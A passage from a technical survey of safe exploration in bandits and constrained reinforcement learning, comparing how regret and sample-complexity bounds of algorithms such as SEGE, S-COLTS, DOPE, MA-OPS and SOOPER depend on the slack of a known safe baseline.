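Because costs are linear, the largest safe ρ is again one sixth. Every patient now receives five sixths of the standard dose and one sixth of the new one. This works only when the agent can blend actions, which rules out treatments such as surgery. It also requires linear costs: if two drugs are harmful only in combination, a calculation based on their separate costs can make a dangerous blend look safe. Under either rule, an individual outcome can still exceed the limit by chance.

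Learning is slower under the stricter rule because a one-sixth step changes the cost by only a sixth of the full difference, while the noise stays the same. The agent needs 36 such rounds to learn as much as it would from one full trial, compared with six rounds when it chooses at random. The table shows how long it takes to learn as much as it would from 100 full trials, if the share stays at its starting value.

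| Slack | Starting share | Rounds with a random choice | Rounds with partial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/6 | 600 | 3,600 |
| 0.05 | 1/11 | 1,100 | 12,100 |
| 0.01 | 1/51 | 5,100 | 260,100 |
| 0 | 0 | Never | Never |

Halving a small slack roughly doubles the time in the first case and quadruples it in the second. An actual algorithm would need less time, because the share rises as its estimates improve.

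### A floor under the reward of every round

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses partial steps to keep the reward above a floor. Its motivating example is a clinical trial of drug combinations, in which no patient should receive a treatment much worse than the best one known so far. In round t, the expected reward of the chosen action must be at least b with probability at least 1 − δₜ. The agent knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀, where b₀ > b. The slack is b₀ − b. Unlike the website's budget, this slack doesn't carry over to later rounds.

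The actions form an ellipsoid, with r as the length of its longest half-axis, and the unknown weight vector has a length of at most S. The expected rewards of two actions can then differ by at most 2Sr, so the agent can safely mix any action into the baseline with a share of up to

(b₀ − b)/(2Sr),

or 1 if this is smaller. As in the treatment example, the share is the slack divided by the worst possible difference.

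The algorithm, SEGE, plays the action that looks best under its current estimates if that action's pessimistic reward reaches the floor and the algorithm has gathered enough information about every direction in the action space. The required amount of information grows like √t. Otherwise, SEGE explores by mixing a random action into a safe one. The safe action is the baseline at first, and later the action with the highest pessimistic reward, provided this reward is at least b₀.

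Khezeli and Bitar prove that SEGE satisfies the safety condition in every round and that its expected regret is at most C√T log T, if the noise has light tails and the permitted risk δₜ doesn't shrink too quickly. This is within a factor of log T of the best possible growth in T. But C depends on the slack. In the proof, the bound on the number of exploration rounds contains a term proportional to √T/ρ², where ρ is the share, so halving a small slack quadruples this term. The bound also contains a constant that grows with the inverse eighth power of a small slack. With the settings of their simulation, this constant is hundreds of trillions of rounds. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows over an extremely long run, but doesn't usefully estimate the loss in a trial.

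In the simulation, the baseline had an expected reward of 2.24, the best action 2.4, and the floor was 80% of the baseline's reward, about 1.79. At the permitted share of 0.224, mixing even the worst action, with a reward of 0.4, into the baseline gives an expected reward of 1.83. SEGE never went below the floor in 250 runs. CLUCB, the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues that is allowed to offset a bad round with earlier good ones, fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first, because mixing random actions into the baseline gives an average reward of about 2.05, but its growth slowed as the set of actions proven safe expanded.

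### When the regret rate worsens

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, has two phases, which *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes while extending the algorithm to several users. The agent first explores by playing random actions from a small set that is safe whatever the unknown weights are. It then keeps only the actions that meet the safety limit under every set of weights still consistent with the data, and plays the most promising of them. In this model, rewards and the safety limit depend on the same weights, so each reward also gives information about safety.

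The regret depends on whether the best action is at the limit. If its cost is below the limit by a known margin, a fixed number of exploration rounds is enough to prove it safe, and the regret afterwards grows like √T, up to logarithms. If its cost equals the limit, no finite amount of data can prove it safe, and the agent has to settle for an action slightly inside. After n exploration rounds the estimates are off by about 1/√n, so the agent loses about that much in each later round. The total loss is then about

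n + T/√n,

and it is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, exploring for 10,000 rounds adds a loss of about 10,000, and the remaining error adds another 10,000. An agent with √T regret would lose about 1,000. Hu and colleagues give T^(2/3) as the algorithm's general rate when the agent knows of no positive margin at the best action.

The slower rate comes from the method, not the safety limit. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) outlines a modified algorithm with regret of order √T log T for the same setting. An agent that learns throughout the run can keep reducing the error that remains after an initial phase.

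The shape of the safe set can also increase regret, an effect that Zibaie and colleagues describe with a measure called sharpness. Moving two limits inwards by 1 cm shifts the corner where they meet by 1.4 cm if they form a right angle, and by 5.8 cm if they form a 20-degree angle. An optimal action at the corner shifts by the same distance. In Zibaie and colleagues' model, users add noise to their responses for privacy. The noise makes the agent's estimates less certain, so the agent has to stay further inside the limits.

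### How slack multiplies an estimation error

Suppose the agent has nearly identified the best policy, whose cost equals the limit, but its upper estimate of that cost is still too high by w. To stay provably safe, it must mix in some of the safe action. The largest permitted share of the best policy is

Γ/(Γ + w),

so the agent gives up at most a fraction w/Γ of the reward gap. With w = 0.02 and a slack of 0.1, it may follow the best policy five sixths of the time. With a slack of 0.01, the same error reduces the share to a third, and the agent loses four times as much.

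The error w shrinks roughly like 1/√t, so it adds up to about √T over a run, and the total loss is about √T/Γ. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* proves bounds of this form for a limit on expected cost. Its algorithm, OPLB, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, and its regret is of order d√T/Γ, up to logarithmic factors. For A separate arms, a related algorithm has regret of order √(AT)/Γ.

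Hu and colleagues extend this to rewards and costs that are not linear and that depend on a context, such as a patient's medical record. The limit applies to each patient, so the agent can't offset a high risk for one with a low risk for another. Their algorithm, CS-UCCB, adds a bonus of w/Γ when it ranks policies, where w is the uncertainty about a policy's cost. The bonus compensates for the reward that caution would sacrifice, so the agent still tries policies whose costs it doesn't yet know well. For a finite number of actions, they prove that with high probability every policy meets the limit from the first round and the regret is at most

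R + W/Γ.

R is the loss from learning about rewards and is of order √(AT). W is the total uncertainty about the costs of the policies used and is of order √T. Both orders omit logarithms and factors for the complexity of the functions. Slack divides only the part of the loss that comes from uncertain costs.

This result requires the set of possible cost functions to be simple enough that relatively few of them closely approximate all the others. The set must also contain every average of its members. Hu and colleagues show with a counterexample that the first condition is not enough, because an agent can fit all past data perfectly and still fail to achieve regret that grows more slowly than T.

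They also assume that one action has the same known cost in every context. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, consider such assumptions unrealistic, because an action that is very safe in one context may not be in another. A standard dose might have plenty of slack for most patients and almost none for someone with kidney disease. It would be more natural to assume a safe policy that chooses a different action for each patient, but the agent would then have to estimate the slack for patients unlike any it has seen. Gangrade and Saligrama regard this as an open problem.

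### Measuring the slack and scaling back

For problems without contexts, Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm, S-COLTS, requires only one action known to be safe with positive slack. The size of the slack can be unknown. The algorithm first plays the safe action until it has estimated the slack, Γ, to within a factor of two, which takes on the order of 1/Γ² rounds. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, for example, reducing the standard error to half the slack takes 400 rounds when the slack is 0.1 and 40,000 when it is 0.01.

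The algorithm then uses Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the current estimates and chooses the action that would be best if the noisy estimates were true. S-COLTS adds noise to the reward and cost estimates together, so that it regularly overestimates the reward of the best action while treating that action as permitted. The chosen action may violate the true limit, so S-COLTS plays a point between the safe action and the chosen one, moving as far toward the chosen action as a pessimistic estimate of the cost allows. When the cost of the safe action is too uncertain, S-COLTS plays the safe action again.

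The theorem assumes that the set of actions is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of two of its members. It also assumes that actions and weight vectors have a length of at most 1 and that the noise has light tails. With probability at least 1 − δ, S-COLTS then never plays an action whose expected cost exceeds a limit, and its regret is of order

(1 + Δ₀/Γ)√(d³T) + d²Δ₀/Γ²,

up to logarithms. The second term covers the rounds in which the algorithm plays the safe action to gather information. Each of those rounds loses Δ₀, so a nearly optimal safe action makes them cheap even if its slack is small.

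Ignoring constants and logarithms, if d = 2, T = 10,000 and Δ₀ = 0.2, the two terms are about 850 and 80 with a slack of 0.1. With a slack of 0.01, they are about 5,900 and 8,000. An agent that always played the safe action would lose 2,000, so at the smaller slack the theorem gives no reason to explore in a run of this length.

Gangrade and Saligrama tested S-COLTS on a problem with nine features and nine limits, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. They compared it with SAFE-LTS, an earlier method that also randomises its reward estimates but uses a more complicated calculation to enforce the limits. Neither method violated a limit in any run, although δ was 10%. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and took 18.7 minutes for all its runs, compared with 96.7 minutes for SAFE-LTS.

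The test provides no evidence about small slack. The safe action set all nine features to zero and had a known cost of zero, so the slack was fixed at 0.27, the limit itself, and the algorithm could skip the rounds that produce the 1/Γ² term. The random changes to the estimates were also only about a tenth as large as the regret theorem requires, though the safety guarantee holds for changes of any size.

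The variant R-COLTS does not require a safe action because it allows some violations. Its regret and total violation are both of order √(d³T), and neither bound depends on slack. The factor Δ₀/Γ in the S-COLTS bound therefore comes from requiring safety in every round. On the same test problem, R-COLTS had a median regret of about 600 after 50,000 rounds, but its total violation was roughly 3,300, an average of 0.07 per round, or about a quarter of the limit.

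*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) allows violations only during an initial period whose length doesn't depend on T. With m limits, the regret is of order (m^0.75/Γ + d)√T, where Γ is now a margin by which some policy satisfies all the limits. This may be an acceptable compromise for a website that exceeds a spending target in its first week, but in a drug trial it would expose the earliest patients to the most risk.

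### Which dependence on slack is unavoidable

All these results are upper bounds, but *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* also proves a lower bound. Gangrade and Saligrama cite it as showing that a term of order Δ₀/Γ² is necessary for any algorithm that must stay within the limit in every round.

An example shows where the square comes from. The limit on expected cost is 0.5 and the safe treatment has cost 0.4, so the slack Γ is 0.1. The new treatment has a higher reward and a cost of either 0.5 or 0.6. If its cost is 0.5, the agent should always use it, but if its cost is 0.6, the agent may use it only half of the time. Until the agent can tell which is true, it must use the new treatment no more than half of the time, and it loses Δ₀/2 per round if the true cost is 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 trials of the new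 treatment, or about 200 rounds. The total loss is therefore about 100Δ₀, which equals Δ₀/Γ².

Suppose the safe treatment has a cost of 0.49 and the new one has a cost of either 0.50 or 0.51. The agent can again give the new treatment at most half the time, but it now needs about 10,000 trials to tell which cost is correct, so the loss rises to about 10,000Δ₀. No algorithm can avoid this loss by exploring more cleverly, because distinguishing the two cases would still take about that many trials.

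The square arises because the error in an average of n noisy measurements falls only like 1/√n. Quantum algorithms can estimate an average with an error that falls like 1/n after n queries, so in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) the corresponding cost of the initial phase is proportional to Δ₀/Γ, without the square.

Gangrade and Saligrama also cite a 2024 lower bound, which shows that regret or total violation must be at least of order √T on every problem of this kind. An agent that never violates the limit must therefore have regret of at least that order. Neither lower bound implies that the √T term must grow as slack shrinks, as it does in the upper bounds for S-COLTS and OPLB. With Δ₀ = 1, a slack of 0.1 and a million rounds, and again ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of features, the term Δ₀√T/Γ is 10,000. The √T lower bound is only 1,000 and the other is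 100, so they don't rule out an algorithm that incurs the extra regret from small slack once, near the start, and then learns as fast as an agent without a limit.

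## Episodic tasks with a cost limit: learning without ever breaking it

In a linear bandit, an action's expected safety cost depends only on the action. In an episodic task it also depends on the states the action leads to, so an agent can't tell which policies are safe until it has learned something about how the environment responds.

The standard model is the constrained MDP (CMDP). An episode has H steps, and each step yields a reward and a safety cost, both between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most τ. It doesn't know the transition probabilities.

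*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example with three states in a circle, six steps per episode and a cost limit of 3 per episode. In each step the agent either moves to the next state, with no cost or reward, or stays where it is, at a cost of 1. The reward for staying, scaled to a maximum of 1, is 1/3 in the first state, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third. (The paper describes these amounts as something to minimise, but they are treated as rewards here because the limit would otherwise never matter.) The best plan from the first state is to move twice, stay in the third state for three steps and then move on, for a total reward of 3 and a total cost of 3. Without the limit, the agent would stay in the third state for all four remaining steps.

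If the limit were 0.6, a fixed sequence of actions could not include even one stay, because each stay has a cost of 1. The best policy would stay once with probability 0.6. An optimal policy in a CMDP may therefore have to choose at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Bura and colleagues add that a planner can't work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state, because whether another stay is allowed depends on what the policy does everywhere else. They instead use linear programming, which optimises the whole policy at once.

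### When good episodes pay for bad ones

In many algorithms for CMDPs, the agent maximises reward minus a weight times the safety cost. The weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the circle, staying in the third state earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, so the agent stays there for four steps at any weight below 1 and never stays at any weight above 1. No weight makes it prefer exactly three stays. If it runs one of these policies per episode, it can meet the limit on average by alternating between them, with a cost of 4 in 75 of 100 episodes and a cost of 0 in the other 25. The total cost of 300 is exactly what the limit allows over 100 episodes, but three quarters of the episodes exceed the limit.

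Whether this counts as a violation depends on the measure. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) add up the differences between cost and limit over all episodes, so the 25 episodes below the limit cancel the 75 above it and the violation is 0. Bura and colleagues count only the amounts above the limit, which gives 75. They require this stricter sum to be 0, so every policy the agent runs must be safe, including those it runs only to learn.

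The agent then needs to know a safe policy before the first episode. In DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), the known safe region is a single baseline policy whose expected cost c₀ is known and below the limit τ. The slack is again Γ = τ − c₀. As in most earlier cases, the guarantee covers only expected cost.

### How DOPE decides what to try

DOPE runs the baseline for a number of episodes K₀ that it calculates in advance. In each later episode, it does the following:

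1. From all the data so far, it estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, with a margin of error for each.
2. It raises the estimated cost of every action in every state by the margin for the cost plus H times the margin for the transitions.
3. It raises the estimated reward by a bonus, which is 3H/Γ times the first of these penalties plus H/Γ times the second.
4. It considers all transition models that are consistent with the data, and finds the policy and model with the highest total reward whose total cost, including the penalties, is at most τ.
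5. It runs that policy for the episode.

The penalties alone would discourage the agent from trying anything unfamiliar. As in the linear bandit algorithm CS-UCCB, the bonus makes up for the reward the agent could lose through this caution. The bonus contains the factor H/Γ because the reward gap in an episode can be as large as H. The free choice of transition model in step 4 is a second source of optimism.

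That choice is safe even though the true environment can be less favourable than the selected model. The true cost exceeds the cost in the selected model by at most the sum of the transition penalties along the way, and step 2 has already added these. Suppose a policy in the circle costs at most 2.4 in the selected model and its transition penalties add up to 0.5. DOPE then counts a cost of at most 2.9, which is within the limit of 3, and the true expected cost is also at most 2.9.

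In early episodes the penalties are so large that no policy passes the test, not even the baseline. Running the baseline reduces the margins along its own path. Once they add up to less than the slack, the baseline passes, so step 4 always has at least one solution. Bura and colleagues prove that this takes at most on the order of

S²AH⁴/Γ²

episodes. In the circle with a baseline cost of 0.6, this is about 4,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the slack were 0.24 instead of 2.4, it would be about 400,000. Because DOPE fixes K₀ in advance, it keeps running the baseline for that long even if the data show earlier that it could leave.

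### The regret theorem

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy DOPE runs is safe. With the same probability, its regret is of order

SH³√(AK)/Γ,

up to logarithms. OptCMDP, a similar algorithm that is allowed to break the limit while it learns, has a regret bound of order SH²√(AK), and its total violation has a bound of the same order. The safety condition therefore multiplies the regret bound by H/Γ, which is 2.5 in the circle with a slack of 2.4 and 60 with a slack of 0.1.

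The theorem omits terms that don't grow with K, which can be very large. One term in the proof is of order S⁴H⁹A/Γ², or about 280 million in the circle. An agent that never left the baseline would lose 2.4 per episode there, so the full bound falls below that agent's total loss only after about 120 million episodes.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) introduces DOPE+, a later variant that reduces the growing part of the bound by a factor of √H. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives the constant term of the DOPE+ bound as order S³AH⁵/Γ². In the circle, this bound falls below the loss from keeping the baseline after about 44,000 episodes. Much of DOPE's bound thus came from loose estimates rather than the safety limit. When the slack is a fixed share of H, the growing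 part of the DOPE+ bound is only √S times the lower bound for learners without any limit.

### DOPE against earlier methods

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on three problems, running each algorithm 20 times. The second problem is a wireless station that streams video to a device. At each step, its fast service has a 90% chance of delivering a packet and its slow service has a 10% chance. The station should keep the device's buffer from running empty, but may use the fast service in at most five of ten steps on average. The third problem is a shop like the one in the inventory section, with a limit on its weekly costs.

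In each problem the limit was H/2. The paper gives the baseline's cost as 20% of the limit in one place and 10% in another. The last column of the table gives K₀ calculated from the formula using the 20% figure, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Problem | States | Steps per episode | Limit | Episodes on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4,000 |
| Video streaming | 21 | 10 | 5 | 550,000 |
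| Shop | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 105,000 |

DOPE never broke the limits in any of the three problems. OptCMDP had lower regret on the streaming and shop problems, but it broke the limits by a large amount. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then more and more slowly. In the shop problem, this change came after K₀ episodes, which matches the theory.

The researchers also tested two earlier algorithms designed to avoid violations. AlwaysSafe, a heuristic with no regret bound, could run only on the circle, where its regret grew linearly. OptPess-LP adds a reward bonus and a cost penalty as DOPE does, but it doesn't choose a favourable transition model. It kept returning to the baseline and had much higher regret than DOPE on all three problems. Its regret bound is larger than DOPE's by a factor of only √S, which is 1.7 in the circle, so one could not have predicted such a large difference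 from the bounds alone.

Less cautious baselines led to slightly lower regret. The theorem suggests the opposite, because a baseline with a cost closer to the limit has less slack. But such a baseline also earns more reward in the episodes the agent spends on it, and the bound doesn't include this effect. The main comparisons all gave the agent generous slack, at least 0.4H, so they are weak evidence of how DOPE would perform against other methods when the slack is small.

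### Limits at every step

An agent with a cost limit per episode can still incur the whole cost in a few steps. A self-driving car that must never make a dangerous manoeuvre needs a limit on each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) studies this case without a known safe region. It assumes that every state has at least one safe action, but the agent doesn't know which actions are safe. Some violations are then unavoidable, so the paper bounds their sum, again counting only the amounts above the limit.

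Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, picks the action with the highest value of

Q − Z × max{g, 0},

where Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward, g is an optimistic estimate of how far the action's cost exceeds the limit, and Z is a penalty factor. An action with little data has a low g and usually carries no penalty, so the agent tries it even though it may be unsafe. This is the "aggressive exploration" of the paper's title. Wei and colleagues argue that finding the dangerous actions early makes most of the later episodes safer.

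Each violation increases Z, and safe steps never reduce it. Z also has a minimum that rises by 1 with every episode. After 1,000 episodes, an estimated excess of 0.01 lowers an action's score by at least 10, the highest reward possible in a ten-step episode. The adjustable penalty weight described above would instead fall after a run of safe steps, and the agent could exceed the limit again.

The analysis covers problems with very many states, where d features describe each state and action. If costs are linear in these features, then over K episodes of H steps the regret is of order √(d³H⁴K) and the total violation is of order H√(dK), up to logarithmic factors. The average violation therefore goes to zero as K grows, although the total can keep growing. With five features, ten steps and a million episodes, the violation bound is about 22,000, or 0.002 per step. With 10,000 episodes it is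 about 2,200, or 0.02 per step, and the regret bound is still higher than the largest possible loss.

Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order Hd√(HK) for regret and √(HK) for violations, so no algorithm can improve on the growth with √K under these assumptions. Violations accumulate because an agent needs many trials to distinguish actions with similar costs. If one action's cost is exactly at the limit and another's exceeds it by 0.01, telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 trials, as with the drug costs of 0.50 and 0.51 in the last section. An agent that uses each action half the time until then accumulates a violation of about 50. With a difference of 0.001, it would take about a million trials and the violation would be about 500.

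LSVI-AE incurs violations because it starts without a known safe region. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that is given one safe action for every state. It has a regret bound of the same order as LSVI-AE's and no violations, but it requires linear costs and action sets of a particular shape.

### Finding a safer baseline

A baseline can be safe and still have very little slack. In the circle, a policy with a cost of 2.9 has a slack of 0.1, while a policy that always moves has a slack of 3. An agent given only the first policy would have to explore very slowly, even though the second is a much safer starting point.

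Zuo and Stradi show how an agent can find such a policy without breaking the limit. In their setting, costs and transitions follow fixed probabilities, but rewards may change arbitrarily from episode to episode. Γ is the slack of the baseline the agent is given, and Γ_max is the largest slack that any policy has, which the agent doesn't know. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with large slack and ignores reward while doing so:

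1. It finds the policy with the largest slack under the most favourable costs and transitions that are consistent with the data. This optimistic slack is at least Γ_max, with high probability.
2. It calculates a pessimistic slack for the same policy under the least favourable costs and transitions.
3. If the slack of the given baseline, or the pessimistic slack of the new policy, is at least half the optimistic slack, the search ends and that policy becomes the baseline.
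4. Otherwise, at the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the new policy and the given baseline, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Once it has run the new policy for an episode, it updates its estimates and starts again.

The final baseline has a slack of at least Γ_max/2. The length of the search depends on the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic slack. Each policy the agent tries in the search has a gap of more than Γ_max/2, since otherwise the search would have ended. As data accumulate, the gaps shrink, and Zuo and Stradi prove that the gaps of the first n policies add up to at most C√n, where C depends on the size of the problem. Together these give

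nΓ_max/2 < C√n, or n < 4C²/Γ_max².

The gap also limits how often the agent has to run the baseline. If the new policy might exceed the limit by 0.5 and the baseline has a slack of 0.1, the agent needs on average five baseline episodes for each episode with the new policy. In general, the number of baseline episodes needed per episode with the new policy is at most about the gap divided by Γ. Since the gaps add up to at most 2C²/Γ_max, the total number of baseline episodes is at most of order C²/(ΓΓ_max). A cruder argument, which assumes the worst mixture in every episode, gives a bound that is larger by a factor of H/Γ_max.

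After the search, MA-OPS uses the new baseline to learn about rewards. It mixes this baseline with promising policies, as the bandit algorithms in the last section do. Its regret over the whole run is of order

√K/Γ_max + 1/(ΓΓ_max),

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. With Γ = 0.01, Γ_max = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is 11,000. An algorithm called S-OPS, which keeps the given baseline throughout, has a bound of order √K/Γ, or 100,000.

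Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm that is safe in every episode must have regret of the same order in some environment, so MA-OPS is optimal in K and both kinds of slack, up to logarithmic factors. The term 1/(ΓΓ_max) comes from a pair of environments that each have two rewarding actions, one with a slack of Γ_max and the other unsafe. The environments differ only in which of the two actions is unsafe. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can safely use these actions in only about a fraction Γ/Γ_max of its episodes, here one in ten. It needs on the order of 1/Γ_max² = 100 trials to tell the environments apart, which takes about 1,000 episodes.

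The term √K/Γ_max comes from a case where the best action's cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it, which is 0.001 for a million episodes. That many episodes aren't enough to tell the two possibilities apart reliably. To be safe under both, the agent has to use a worse action, whose cost is 0.1 below the limit, in about 1% of episodes, or about 10,000, even if the best action is allowed.

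This second argument doesn't require the rewards to change, so it suggests an answer to the question that the lower bounds for linear bandits left open. An agent that must never exceed its limit can't deal with small slack once, near the start, and then learn as fast as an agent without a limit. But the proof uses one-step episodes with three actions, so it doesn't show whether the dependence of MA-OPS on the number of states and the episode length is also optimal.

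### How many samples a strict limit requires

A separate line of research studies how much data an agent needs before it can return a good policy, without restricting what happens while it collects the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) assumes a simulator that produces a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The returned policy's reward must be within ε of that of the best policy that meets the cost limit. In the relaxed version, the returned policy's cost may exceed the limit by up to ε, and in the strict version it may not exceed the limit.

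They work with tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. If H stands for the effective length of such a task, the required numbers of samples are of order

SAH³/ε² for the relaxed version and SAH⁵/(ε²Γ_max²) for the strict one.

The relaxed version needs no more data than an ordinary MDP, up to logarithmic factors. The strict version needs H²/Γ_max² times as much, and Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. With a cost error of w, the agent may have to reject the best policy and lose about Hw/Γ_max in reward. To keep this loss below ε, it has to estimate the cost to within εΓ_max/H, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

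The table shows the result for 20 states, five actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Largest slack of any policy | Samples if small violations are allowed | Samples if none are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 40 million |
| 1 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 100 billion |

Both upper bounds come from the same algorithm with different settings. It builds a model from the samples and uses an adjustable penalty to find a policy for a limit that is slightly loosened in the relaxed version and slightly tightened in the strict one. Setting the tightening requires a value for Γ_max, which Vaswani and colleagues show the algorithm can estimate to within a factor of two from additional samples. For problems with several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025)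 notes that the largest slack is hard to estimate in practice and that any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, though this requires more samples.

Later work extends these results to other settings, but the bounds still depend on the slack. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) gives a method for problems described by features and recovers the same two orders as a special case. For tasks that never reset, where the limit applies to the long-run average cost, the upper bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also grows with the inverse square of the slack.

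Liu, Li and Yang drop the simulator, so their agent has to reach each state by acting in the environment. They prove bounds of the same two orders, now counted in episodes. In the strict version, "zero violation" describes only the policy returned at the end. While learning, the agent uses optimistic estimates of cost, so some of its episodes can exceed the limit. Throughout, it aims for a limit that is lower by εΓ_max/(2H), or 0.005 if ε = 0.1, Γ_max = 1 and H = 10. Over enough episodes, this margin offsets the violations. The returned policy picks one of the policies from the run at random, so its expected cost is their average, which meets the limit even if some of them don't.

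Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound also applies to agents that must stay safe while they learn, because a simulator could reproduce every episode such an agent runs. An agent like DOPE therefore needs at least as much data as the lower bound to return a near-optimal safe policy, and it must collect that data with policies it can already prove safe.

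## Robot control with a backup policy: a bound set beside measured costs

DOPE makes a separate estimate for each state and action. This doesn't suit a robot, which needs a model that also makes predictions for situations the robot has never been in. Wendl and colleagues proved a regret bound for SOOPER, an algorithm that learns such a model, and tested it on a real race car.

A single backup policy serves as the known safe region. Engineers can train it in a simulator or from a limited set of recorded data, and they make it cautious by penalising behaviour whose effects are uncertain. It should respect the safety limit but may earn little reward. In the race car test, the car must reach a goal behind three tyres, and the backup policy takes a slow route around them.

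### An earlier approach based on stability

In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and three colleagues published a method that defines safety as stability. It uses a Lyapunov function, which is like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the function's value falls at every step, the system returns to its resting point. The safe region is a set of states in which the controller provably lowers this value, and it can grow as the agent learns how the system moves.

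The method is hard to apply to most robots. According to Wendl and colleagues, it has to divide the state space into a grid to calculate the safe region. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. It also requires someone to reset the system at every step. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes this as access to a simulator that can start from any state, which a robot learning in the real world doesn't have.

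### Handing over before the limit is at risk

SOOPER avoids mapping the safe states. It only needs to know whether the backup could still finish the episode within the limit. In the theory, episodes go on indefinitely but later rewards and costs count for less. An amount that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At each step, SOOPER does the following:

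1. It adds up the discounted safety cost so far, C.
2. It lets the learned policy propose an action.
3. It estimates the cost, Q, of taking that action and then following the backup for the rest of the episode. The estimate uses the model's best guess of how the robot moves, plus a penalty at each step that is proportional to the model's uncertainty.
4. It executes the action if C + γᵗQ is below the limit τ. Otherwise the backup takes over. The safety proof assumes that the backup then stays in control until the episode ends.

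The penalty replaces a search for the worst model consistent with the data, which would be too hard to compute. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under that worst model.

Suppose the limit is 10, and ignore discounting.

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
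| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Learned policy |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | Learned policy |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | Backup |

In step 3, the learned policy proposes a short cut between two tyres, and the test rejects it. Handing over to the backup is safe because the test in step 2 already included the cost of one more action followed by the backup, and the expected total was at most 9. In a later episode, more data might reduce the penalty in step 3 from 3 to 1. The sum would then be 9, and the car could try the short cut.

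### Simulated episodes that end at the handover

SOOPER trains the learned policy inside its own model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as an action fails the safety test. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's return from that state.

Suppose the short cut would earn 50 but fails the test, a wider route earns 40 and passes, and the backup earns 30. In simulation, the episode ends when the short cut fails the test, and the agent receives only the backup's 30, so it learns to take the wider route. If the episode continued past the failed test, the agent would learn to prefer the short cut. On the real track, the backup would then take over each time, and the car would earn 30. The agent needs no separate penalty for safety cost, so engineers can train it with standard methods for unconstrained problems.

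Wendl and colleagues tested this idea by removing the early endings. In a cart-pole task and in the simulated race car, the agent then kept incurring high costs, whereas with early endings its costs fell and the backup took over less and less often.

An agent that only maximised this reward might never collect the data needed for the short cut to pass. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, even if the predicted reward there is low. Earlier methods usually explored first and pursued reward afterwards, but SOOPER does both from the first episode, which allows Wendl and colleagues to bound the reward lost over the whole run.

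### The theorem and its conditions

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode, and the regret over K episodes is of order

I^(7/2) √K,

where I is the most information that about K log K steps can provide about the robot's dynamics. The theorem assumes that:

- the noise in the robot's movements is normally distributed and independent from step to step;
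- the dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants;
- the dynamics have a known bound on their roughness relative to a kernel, as in the rover's Gaussian process models;
- the model's error bars contain the true dynamics;
- the backup meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start, and from every state it costs no more than the optimal policy;
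- the optimal policy's expected cost is strictly below the limit.

The proof splits the regret in each episode into two losses. One is the loss from planning with an imperfect model, which an agent without a safety limit also has. The other is the reward the optimal policy would lose to interruptions if SOOPER ran it under the safety test. The test can interrupt it only when the model's uncertainty is large compared with the optimal policy's margin below the limit. Both losses are therefore at most a constant times the model's uncertainty.

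The exploration bonus rewards the agent for visiting uncertain states, so the uncertainty along its own path is large enough to cover these losses. The agent also collects data in those states, which reduces the uncertainty in later episodes. Summing the uncertainty over all episodes, partly with a lemma from Vignola and colleagues, gives a total of order √(IK), up to logarithmic factors. The remaining factor of I³ comes from the widths of the confidence intervals.

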